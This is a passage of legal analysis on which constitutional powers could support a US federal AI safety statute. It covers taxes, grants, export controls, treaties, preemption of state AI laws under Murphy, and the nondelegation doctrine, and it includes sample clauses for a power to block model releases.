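A registry based on a tax also depends on the tax continuing to raise money. In 2025 Congress cut the $200 tax on making or transferring silencers and several other weapons to zero but kept the registration rules. Some states and gun rights groups then sued, arguing that the rules no longer had a constitutional basis (OPB, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, 2026). In *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed in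 August 2026 and barred the government from enforcing the rules against the plaintiffs, their members and their customers.

The government argued that registration still helped it collect a separate annual tax on gun businesses. The judge was not persuaded, because officials had recorded about 2.2 million weapon transfers in 2025 and rejected only 691 applications over issues with the business tax.

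An AI statute should therefore never give tested models a 100 percent discount. In the example above, the remaining $2 million would keep the registry connected to revenue even if every developer ran the tests. A later Congress could still undo the registry, perhaps unintentionally, by cutting the rate to zero in a budget bill.

### Grants and federal purchasing

Congress can also make grants conditional on following safety rules. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court assumed that Congress might lack the power to set a national drinking age itself. It required that the spending serve the general welfare and that the condition be clearly stated, relate to the purpose of the funds, and not lead the recipient to violate the Constitution.

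The Court added that an offer of money can become compulsion, and in *NFIB* it found for the first time that Congress's offer had done so. The Affordable Care Act offered states extra money to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, a state that refused would have lost all its federal Medicaid funds. Those funds made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than half of 1 percent of South Dakota's budget.

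Both cases concerned states, as does *Artificial Authority* (Estrada, 2025), which examines the administration's attempt to use federal funds to discourage state AI laws. For an AI safety statute, conditions on funding for universities and private laboratories would be more useful. Congress could require any laboratory that accepts a federal AI research grant to report large training runs, secure the weights and test the resulting models. These conditions would cover much of the academic work for which the link to commerce is weakest.

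A grant condition would be safest if it applied only to the research the grant pays for. A condition on a university's other activities would be less closely related to the grant, and it could raise First Amendment problems if it restricted what researchers publish. A laboratory with enough private money could avoid the condition by turning down the grant.

Federal purchasing works in a similar way. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom to deal with and on what terms. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) proposed that federal, state and local governments buy AI services only from companies that kept their safety commitments to the White House. It argued that governments would be the dominant buyers in defense, health care and education, and that the Court would find it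 difficult to interfere with their choices as customers.

The proposal is legally strong because a purchasing term is part of a bargain, but that also limits it, since a company that rejects the term loses a sale but breaks no law. For example, a developer that could earn $500 million from a federal contract, but only by delaying a new model at a cost of $2 billion in private sales, would probably give up the contract. A term about the product the government buys would also not apply to a more dangerous model that the company keeps for its own research, unless the contract covered the whole company.

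Purchasing terms are a good way to establish testing practices, especially among companies that want military or health care customers. But they are unlikely to stop a company that has decided to take a risk, because the most the government can usually do is buy from another company.

### Defense and foreign commerce

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy. These powers would readily support safety rules for military AI and security rules for contractors that handle classified work. They would probably also support measures to stop foreign governments from stealing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills.

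Congress's war powers can reach civilian life. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld federal rent control after the fighting in the Second World War had ended, because the war had caused the housing shortage. But it warned that if Congress could use the war power in peacetime to address every lasting effect of a war, that power might swallow up all its other powers.

The defense rationale could be stretched to cover ordinary AI research, since almost any powerful technology matters to national defense, as do steel, food and education. Judges often defer to Congress on security and might well accept a rule for models that tests have shown can attack military networks. They would have more reason to doubt a defense rationale for rules about a university's medical model.

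Export controls rest mainly on the power over foreign commerce. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send sensitive technology abroad, and it has used its export powers to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, for policy reasons and not because a court had found it unconstitutional.

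These controls can apply to work done inside the United States. The department generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country, so an AI company with foreign engineers might need licenses for work that never leaves its building. But a company that trained a model with American staff and used it only in the United States would have exported nothing, even though the model could still escape human control.

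Congress might try to close this gap by placing conditions on imports, since most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. It could admit the chips only if the buyer agreed to register them and report large training runs. The foreign commerce power would probably support a condition that applied at the border. A condition that followed the chip through every later sale would be harder to defend. For chips made in the United States, Congress would have to rely on the interstate commerce power.

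### Treaties to limit AI development

An international agreement to limit AI development could give Congress another source of power. The President makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Many treaties do not bind private companies until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The question is whether that law may go further than Congress could without the treaty.

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress can pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it would lack the power to pass that law otherwise. Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds in 1913, and two federal district courts had held that it exceeded Congress's powers. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a similar law in 1918. Missouri objected that the states controlled their own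 wildlife. Justice Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, so was the law, as a necessary and proper means of carrying it out.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) left that ruling in place but made it riskier to rely on. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a law that carried out the international ban on chemical weapons. The majority avoided the constitutional question by holding that the law did not cover her crime, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over the prosecution of local assaults.

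Three justices would have gone further. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, argued that the Constitution gives Congress power to help the President *make* treaties, for example by paying for negotiators, but no extra power to carry them out. Justices Thomas and Alito also thought that a treaty must concern a matter of genuine international interest, and that local assaults do not meet that test.

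Scalia drew on an argument from Nicholas Rosenkranz's *Executing the Treaty Power* (2005). Rosenkranz objected that *Holland* lets the President, the Senate and a foreign government expand Congress's powers without amending the Constitution. Oddly, Congress would also lose the extra power if the other country ended the treaty.

Defenders of *Holland*, including David Golove in *Treaty-Making and the Nation* (2000), argue that the framers wanted a national government that could keep its promises abroad. Under the Articles of Confederation, states had violated the peace treaty with Britain and Congress had been unable to stop them. If Rosenkranz is right, the United States could again make a binding promise that no branch of its federal government had the power to keep. A treaty is also difficult to use as a pretext because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

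Suppose the United States and China agreed by treaty to ban training runs above 10^27 operations and to allow inspections, and Congress then made it a crime to exceed the limit. Under *Holland*, the law could cover every such run in the country, including a university run with no connection to commerce. To satisfy *Bond*, Congress should state expressly that the ban applies to civilian research inside the United States. A limit on frontier training would also be much closer to its treaty's subject than the thumb burn in *Bond* was to chemical warfare.

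If the Court adopted Scalia's view instead, the law would need another source of power, and the commerce power would probably be enough for nearly all runs of that size. A treaty would add most in the few cases the commerce power might not cover. A nonbinding accord made by the President, or an agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both chambers rather than two-thirds of the Senate, would add much less, because *Holland* rests on the treaty power. A treaty also cannot remove individual rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court refused to let an international agreement deprive American civilians of a jury trial.

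### Relying on several powers at once

Congress often relies on more than one power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs both civilian reactors and weapons material, contains findings about interstate commerce and the common defense. An AI statute could and should do the same, because a court that rejects one power as a basis for the law may accept another. In *NFIB*, the Supreme Court upheld the insurance requirement under the taxing power even though the commerce power did not support it.

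The Court said in *Woods* that a law's validity does not depend on Congress naming the power behind it, but *Silencer Shop* suggests that leaving it out is still risky. After rejecting the tax argument, the judge refused to consider whether the commerce power could support the gun registry, because he saw no sign that Congress had relied on it. Two other sections of the National Firearms Act mention interstate commerce or imports, and he took this as evidence that Congress had deliberately left commerce out of the rest.

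That reasoning may not survive an appeal. The Fifth Circuit wrote in 1994 that the same Act could rest on either power, though the judge dismissed that passage as unnecessary to the 1994 decision. Still, a drafter could easily guard against that reasoning. An AI statute could declare that Congress enacts every section under each power that supports it, and its findings could cover the national market, the security threat and any treaty the statute carries out.

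Every provision needs at least one power that fully supports it, perhaps with help from the Necessary and Proper Clause. Congress cannot combine a weak commerce argument with a weak defense argument to make a sufficient one, and both may fail. A backup power may also support less than the commerce power would. If the commerce power failed, the taxing power could support a charge on training runs but not a ban on them, and a grant condition would bind only the laboratories that took the money.

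A single provision cannot always be justified under two constitutional powers. Regulators usually want larger fines for deliberate violations, but a charge that rises with intent looks less like a tax. Congress should therefore put the fine in the regulatory part of the statute and a separate charge on training runs in the tax code, to be collected by the IRS. The charge should apply to all large runs, whether or not they break a safety rule, so that it can survive as a tax even if a court strikes down the fine.

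## Enlisting states and overriding their laws

An AI safety statute could enlist state officials to help enforce federal rules, or it could override state AI laws so that developers face a single set of duties. Congress may regulate AI companies directly, but it may not give orders to state governments, and a carelessly drafted provision of either kind can amount to such an order.

### Orders that Congress may not give

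The anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from ordering states to pass, repeal or enforce laws. The Supreme Court first struck down a statute on this ground in *New York v. United States* (1992). The statute required states that failed to arrange for the disposal of their low-level radioactive waste to either take ownership of it or regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers, even though the work was fairly routine.

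In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the rule to prohibitions. A federal law had forbidden most states to "authorize" sports betting, but had not made betting itself a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed part of its own ban so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. They argued that Congress had only forbidden New Jersey to do something, not commanded it to act. The Court called this distinction "empty," because either way Congress would be controlling what a state legislature could vote for.

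The Court's reasons for the rule also apply to AI. If Congress ordered California to inspect data centers, the state would have to pay for the inspections, and voters might blame the governor for a policy Congress chose. Even a severe danger would not justify an exception, because the Court said in *New York* that even a particularly strong federal interest does not let Congress command a state to regulate.

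States must obey federal laws that apply equally to everyone engaged in an activity. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld federal limits on sharing drivers' personal information that bound both states and private companies. A state university that trained a covered model would therefore have to follow the same testing rules as a company.

### Murphy's test for preemption

Preemption is lawful because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. But the clause gives Congress no additional power. Under *Murphy*, a preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's listed powers and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states.

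The sports betting law failed the second requirement. A casino that took bets without state permission would not have violated the provision, and the provision gave nobody a federal right to bet. Riggs explains in *Moratoria After Murphy* that federal marijuana law works differently because Congress banned possession itself. A state may legalize marijuana under its own law, but the federal ban still applies to anyone who possesses it.

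Safety advocates could easily repeat the sports betting mistake by writing that "no state may authorize the release of an untested frontier model," which would be an order to state legislatures. A clause with the wording "no company may release an untested frontier model" would instead regulate companies, and a state law permitting the release would not protect them.

Developers want a clause that overrides state laws. One draft might read, "No state may enforce a law regulating the development of AI models," and another, "A developer that complies with this Act may develop AI models free of any additional state duty." The commerce power would support both drafts for commercial models. The second also clearly meets the other requirement, because it gives private companies a right.

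The first draft reads like an order to the states, but it may still be valid. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 said that no state shall "enact or enforce" laws relating to airline rates, routes or services. In *Murphy*, the Court nevertheless read the Act as giving airlines a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. A court could read the first AI draft the same way, but the second draft would not depend on such a reading. The substance matters more than the wording, though, and both drafts become harder to defend if the rest of the statute places no duties on developers.

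### A freeze with no federal rules behind it

The House of Representatives passed a freeze of this kind in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years, without any federal safety rules to replace them. It exempted some laws, including those whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

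Critics called the freeze commandeering. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued that the freeze was not even written to regulate private conduct. The airline law, by contrast, was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, so it was reasonable to read it as giving airlines a limited right. If every ban on state laws automatically gave companies a right to be free of those laws, Congress could defend almost any command to a state as preemption.

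Riggs thinks preemption without federal rules is constitutional but a bad idea. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited. Congress has also created rights without a regulatory program, as in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. And in *Printz*, the Court struck down an order to local police even though Congress had also regulated gun sales. Riggs reasons that if adding rules for private actors cannot make a command to the states constitutional, leaving those rules out cannot turn preemption into such a command.

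A freeze that applies only to new state laws is more complicated, because it is difficult to say what conduct the federal law protects. In Riggs's example, California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then freezes state AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban after the freeze. Students may then use AI to write essays in Montana but not in California. Riggs answers that the federal law protects people from a certain kind of state law, and suggests that Congress say so directly by making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a given date.

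Riggs probably has the better reading of *Murphy*. The Supreme Court described preemption as resting on a federal law that "imposes restrictions or confers rights" on private actors, and immunity from state duties is a right in the ordinary sense. But the Court also mentioned the federal constraints on airlines, and a judge who agreed with the critics could treat those as essential. Congress could remove most of this risk by including real federal duties in the law.

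The House freeze had another problem that federal duties for developers would not have solved. *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (Goodman, 2025) points out that the freeze seemed to cover a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Blocking that bill would free no company from a duty and would only tell Texas how to run its own agencies, which is probably commandeering however Congress words it.

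Senate negotiators cut the freeze from ten years to five, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, so no court had to rule on it. Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Senator Marsha Blackburn, said that "we can't just run over good state protection laws" (quoted in Farlow, *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*). In November, House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time in the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025).

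### A freeze paired with federal duties

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing AI development and set federal safety rules. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use internally. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

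This draft would be much easier to defend under *Murphy* than the 2025 freeze, because a court could read it as giving large developers a right to follow one set of rules instead of several. The argument is weaker for a company with $50 million in revenue, which would escape state laws on development without taking on the main federal duties. In that case, the draft would look more like the 2025 freeze. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting preemption to developers covered by those duties.

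The line between development and use would also cause disputes. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026) notes that companies update their models with information from users' conversations. If a state restricted what a chatbot company could do with those conversations, the company would say the law regulates development, and the state would say it regulates use. Courts often read unclear preemption clauses narrowly, so developers have as much reason as the states to want a precise definition.

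### Why an executive order cannot preempt

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told other agencies to look for ways to override those laws or penalize states for them. But an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and the President's signature alone does not make it binding on states or companies. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the order did not claim to preempt any state law.

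A federal agency can preempt state law through regulation, but generally only if Congress has given it the authority. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. But Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain how its ban on deceptive business practices overrides some state AI laws. Bullock doubts that argument too, because a state law against algorithmic discrimination does not require a company to deceive anyone.

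The task force began work in January 2026 and soon succeeded in Colorado, which had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the episode is better evidence that a federal lawsuit can pressure a state than that the law was unconstitutional.

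The order also encouraged lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. Farlow thinks a patchwork of state AI laws could be such a burden. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's animal welfare rules for pork, despite their large effects on farmers elsewhere. Frazier, a critic of state AI laws with national reach, accepts in *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026) that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine. Congress can remove the remaining risk to state laws it wants to keep by expressly authorizing them.

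### Withholding money from states with AI laws

The December order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to withhold certain broadband grant money from states with laws on the list. The money came from a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021, and probably more than $21 billion of it was at risk. WLF reported that the department had not published the list by late June 2026.

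The main objection is that Congress, not the President, decides what states must do to receive federal money. Congress set a formula for dividing the broadband funds and did not mention AI laws. The administration had already lost a similar case in November 2025, when a federal district court in Rhode Island rejected its attempt to make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The court held that the condition exceeded the Transportation Department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the constitutional limits on spending.

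States might still lose a suit over the broadband money. The program's statute exempts its funding decisions from the usual ban on arbitrary agency action. In suits brought under the statute, courts may overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thinks states would have at least a decent chance of overcoming these obstacles, but a long delay in payment could discourage a state from regulating even if it would eventually win.

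Congress could write the condition into a statute, which would answer the objection about presidential power. The condition would still have to pass the clarity, relatedness and coercion tests for all federal grants. The Senate's version of the 2025 freeze would have put broadband money at risk only in states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funds. That made it less coercive than a threat to money states already expected, but the link between broadband cables and AI safety laws was weak.

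Grant conditions are also a poor way to create a uniform national rule. Bullock quotes two commentators who observed that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. Most of the leading American labs are in California, so the conditions would put little pressure on the state whose laws affect those labs most.

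### Using state capacity lawfully

Congress can invite states to help enforce an AI statute as long as they remain free to refuse. It could write that a state attorney general "may" sue a developer for violating a federal safety duty, and it could pay states that choose to inspect data centers. Changing "may" to "shall" would make the provision an order of the kind the Court struck down in *Printz*. A state could stop helping at any time, so the federal regulator would need enough staff to do the work alone.

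Congress can also lawfully use conditional preemption, in which a state may run its own program if the program meets federal standards, and the federal government regulates directly if the state declines. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for coal mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). After *Murphy*, the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) suggested that Congress could take a similar approach to sports betting by banning it nationally except under state programs that met federal standards.

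Congress could use conditional preemption for AI by banning the release of any covered model that had not passed federal tests or the tests of an approved state program. California might well want to run such a program, while a state with no frontier developers could leave testing to the federal government. Conditional preemption is less attractive for tests that require classified information about weapons or cyberattacks, because a state agency may not be able to obtain it.

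Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. This would be legally simple, because the statute would impose duties on companies without dictating what states enact. It would also preserve protections that states had already adopted. But developers might have to follow several sets of rules.

Even if federal law sets only a minimum standard, a stricter state law can still conflict with a federal rule. Suppose federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gave them 24. A developer could obey both by reporting within 24 hours. But if federal law required a developer to keep a security flaw secret for 30 days and the state required immediate publication, the developer could not obey both, and the federal rule would prevail. The federal statute should say that it displaces state law only when a developer cannot obey both. Otherwise a developer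 might argue that the 24-hour deadline undermined a balance Congress intended to strike.

If Congress includes a preemption clause, it should make sure the safety duties can survive without it. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court struck down the entire sports betting law because it concluded that Congress would not have wanted the remaining provisions on their own. An AI statute would be open to the same argument if legislators had publicly described it as a trade in which developers accept federal duties in return for freedom from state law. A severability clause stating that the duties stand even if the preemption clause is struck down would make that argument much harder to win.

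## How much discretion Congress may give an AI regulator

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute that rests on a valid power can still fail if Congress leaves too much of the lawmaking to an agency. The Supreme Court applies this limit leniently. It has struck down a law for giving the executive branch too much discretion only twice, both times in 1935, and it rejected another challenge by 6 to 3 in June 2025. An AI safety statute that gives the regulator reasonable guidance would therefore very probably survive. But the three dissenters wanted tighter limits, and a regulator with the power to halt frontier training would give them a good case in which to argue for those limits again.

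### The intelligible principle test

The Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers" that it grants. It doesn't expressly forbid Congress to delegate them, and Whittingham's *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* traces the rule against delegation to the Constitution's structure rather than its text. Lawmaking is hard to tell apart from carrying out a law, because officials who carry out a law nearly always have to make some choices. In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), Chief Justice Marshall separated important subjects, which Congress must regulate itself, from less important ones, where it may make a general provision and let others "fill up the details."

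The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the President to adjust import duties to make up the difference between American and foreign production costs. The Court upheld the law because it contained an "intelligible principle" that the President had to follow.

The Court found no intelligible principle in two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era law. One part let the President ban interstate shipments of oil pumped beyond state quotas, but gave no policy on when or why to do so. The Court struck it down in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). The other part let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry. New York poultry butchers wrote one of these codes, which often made it a crime to let customers pick their own chickens. Justice Cardozo called this "delegation running riot"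 when the Court struck down the second part in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935).

Since then the Court has accepted some very general instructions, such as to license broadcasters in the "public interest." In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health." The Court read "requisite" to mean no stricter and no looser than necessary.

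*Whitman* also requires Congress to give more guidance when it gives an agency more power. An agency needs little guidance to define a "country elevator," which stores grain, but substantial guidance to set standards that affect the entire national economy. Congress could therefore let an AI regulator design the form for incident reports with almost no guidance, but it would need to give much more if the regulator could stop a company from releasing its main product.

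### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a 2006 law that requires sex offenders to register. Congress let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of the law to people convicted before it passed, a group of about 500,000. Herman Gundy was one of them, and a federal court convicted him of failing to register, a crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

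The Court upheld the law by 5 to 3. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read it to require the Attorney General to register all earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left little discretion. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but said that if a majority were willing to reconsider the whole doctrine, "I would support that effort" (quoted in Reason).

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He thought later judges had stretched *J.W. Hampton* far beyond its meaning. In his view, Congress may set a policy and leave the details to an agency, or make a rule that applies only once an official finds certain facts. It may also give the President wide discretion over matters that already belong to the executive, such as foreign affairs.

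Gorsuch would ask whether the statute leaves the agency only factual findings to make, whether it lists the facts and criteria the agency must use, and, most importantly, whether Congress made the policy judgments. The sex offender law failed his test because the Attorney General could apply all, some, or none of its requirements to people convicted before it passed, and could change his mind at any time.

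This "details" test is probably less drastic than it sounds. Gorsuch cited with approval a 1911 decision that let the Secretary of Agriculture write rules to protect public forests from "destruction" and "depredations," and he accepted that a detail can have large consequences. He also admitted that it can be difficult to tell what counts as a detail, so a drafter can't be sure in advance that a clause will pass the test.

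### What the Court decided in 2025

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Federal law requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue to set the share of that revenue each must pay. The share was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022.

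The nonprofit Consumers' Research, one company and several consumers challenged the payments. They argued that Congress had let the FCC set a tax with no limit on the amount. The Fifth Circuit ruled for them, partly because a private company helps the FCC with the estimates.

The Supreme Court reversed on June 27, 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must set out the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority clearly enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. The statute told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the subsidies. The challengers argued that this word set only a minimum. Kagan replied that it also sets a maximum. She gave the example of a friend who orders 500 boxes of pizza for five people, which is not a "sufficient" amount because it is far more than they need.

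The statute also limits what the FCC can subsidize, and without such limits that maximum would mean little. Congress named the people who were to benefit, and the Court read the statute to allow subsidies only for services that are essential, affordable and already used by most residential customers. The challengers also wanted Congress to set a dollar cap. Kagan pointed out that a cap of $5 trillion would meet that demand without limiting the FCC at all.

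Another part of the opinion is particularly useful to people drafting AI laws. Congress had described the subsidized services as an "evolving" level that the FCC should update as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency rewrite its own mandate, but the Court thought some such provision almost inevitable, because a law that promised every home a landline would soon have become obsolete. An AI statute could let the regulator update its tests, as long as their purpose stayed fixed.

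Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the law failed even the ordinary test. He considered the payments a tax, and the Court had never let an agency tax people domestically unless Congress set the rate. The rate had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change to the statute. The majority answered that total collections had grown only modestly after inflation, from $7.4 billion in 1999 to $8.4 billion in 2024. (The rate rose partly because the phone revenue it applies to had shrunk.)

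Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it. The statute requires the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and the FCC had long said that a service need not meet every criterion. Kagan held that it must meet all of them. If judges treated a vague AI statute the same way, it might survive, but the regulator could discover during a lawsuit that it had much less power than it thought. Congress can avoid this by specifying which conditions the agency must find are met and which it need only consider.

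Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately. He acknowledged that the intelligible principle test "has historically not packed much punch," but thought other doctrines had eased most of the worries about broad delegations. For example, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they require clear authorization for major rules. He added that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. He was more worried about agencies outside the President's control, and suggested that these agencies might have to send their rules to Congress for approval.

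The *Harvard Law Review* case note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) called Kavanaugh's retreat from his earlier interest in a stricter doctrine "especially striking." Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, also sided with Kagan. The dissenters needed two more votes, and the two justices most likely to provide them had joined the majority.

Lower courts could still tighten the doctrine without a new test. A writer for Notice & Comment noted that all three main opinions emphasized reading broad phrases in context and requiring more guidance from Congress when it grants more power, and thought lower courts might develop both ideas. A statute giving one official control over frontier AI would be an obvious candidate for this stricter review.

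### Justice Thomas and due process

Justice Thomas has since gone further than Gorsuch. He argued in dissent that nondelegation is partly a rule of due process in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where the Supreme Court rejected the President's emergency tariffs. The Fifth Amendment says the government may not take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Thomas traces this to Magna Carta, which allowed the king to punish people only under the law of the land. A royal proclamation did not count as law, so in 1611 Chief Justice Coke held that the king could not create a new offense by banning new buildings in London.

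In Thomas's view, an agency rule has the same defect as the proclamation if people can lose their freedom or property for breaking it, so Congress cannot delegate the power to write such rules, even in unambiguous terms. He includes the regulation of interstate commerce in this "core" power. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that Congress may delegate its other powers because using them affects privileges at most. Thomas puts foreign commerce, federal property and support for the armed forces in this group.

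Under this theory, Congress could give the President very loose instructions on exporting model weights or buying military AI. But it could not let an agency write binding safety rules for a model sold within the United States, however detailed its instructions. The theory would also invalidate much of modern federal regulation.

Thomas wrote only for himself, and Gorsuch disagreed with him about which powers are legislative. Another writer for Notice & Comment objected that the Constitution's list of congressional powers defines legislative power, yet Thomas treats some powers on the list as not really legislative. The objection is strong, since Article I describes all the powers it grants Congress as legislative. Still, Thomas, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh all accept broader delegation in foreign affairs. An AI statute should therefore put its export rules in a separate section, so that they don't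 depend on how courts treat the domestic rules.

### Two ways to write a power to block a model

Suppose Congress wants the Secretary of Commerce to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. It could write a short public-interest clause:

> The Secretary may block the release of any AI model if the Secretary considers it in the public interest to do so.

Or it could write a longer named-harms clause:

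> The Secretary shall block the release of a covered model if tests under this Act show that it would give a person without expert training substantial help in making a weapon able to kill 1,000 people, or in cutting off power or water to 100,000 people. The Secretary shall weigh the severity of the harm, the strength of the developer's safeguards, and whether the same help is available elsewhere. If added safeguards or a limited release would remove the danger, the Secretary shall order those instead. An order lasts 180 days, and the Secretary may renew it only on new findings. This section expires after six years.

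The government would defend the public-interest clause by citing the broadcasting cases. But the Court has said that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and does not mean the general welfare. If the rest of the Act dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, a judge could read the clause to cover only those dangers, and it would probably survive in that narrower form. If the Act contained little else, the clause would closely resemble the oil provision in *Panama Refining*. On its face, it would let the Secretary block a model for threatening jobs or for giving answers the President disliked.

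The public-interest clause would almost certainly fail Gorsuch's test. In *Consumers' Research* he accepted that the phrase has a concrete meaning in broadcasting, where the government hands out a limited number of publicly owned frequencies. A developer's model is not public property, and one company's release does not prevent another's. Gorsuch also said that Congress must give far more detailed instructions to regulate an entire industry than to design a tax stamp.

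The named-harms clause would easily pass the current test because it states a policy, sets boundaries, and is much more specific than "requisite to protect the public health." It would also have a decent chance under Gorsuch's test, because Congress chose the harms and the Secretary mostly has to determine whether a model fits the description.

The clause's weak point is that it requires the regulator to weigh several factors without ranking them. Gorsuch has criticized this kind of weighing. Borrowing from an earlier case, he compared it to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with biology, has fairly good safeguards, and resembles a foreign model that anyone can download. The clause gives no rule for which of these facts should decide the matter. Congress could rank the factors, for instance by providing that availability elsewhere counts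 only if the public can already get the same help free.

The best precedent for the named-harms clause is *Touby v. United States* (1991), which upheld a law letting the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety." The Attorney General first had to consider how people abused the drug and the risk to public health. Gorsuch wrote in *Gundy* that *Touby* may have begun to point the Court back toward the right questions, because it seemed to treat the Attorney General's job as essentially fact-finding.

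Neither test requires the expiry date, but it addresses a separate concern. *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Amar, 2026) describes a "retrieval problem" that Gorsuch took up in *Learning Resources*. Once Congress has delegated a power, a later President can use it in ways Congress never intended, and will probably veto any attempt to take it back. With an expiry date, a majority in either chamber can end the power by refusing to renew it.

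If an AI safety law has an expiry date, an ordinary deadlock in Congress could remove the country's protection against dangerous models. Congress could reduce this risk by putting the expiry date only on the regulator's power to block releases and keeping the reporting and testing duties permanent.

### Leaving only a fact for the agency to find

Congress can delegate most safely by writing the whole rule into the statute and letting an official decide only whether the triggering facts exist. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee and several other goods free of duty. The law told the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable." Congress had already set the rates that would then apply.

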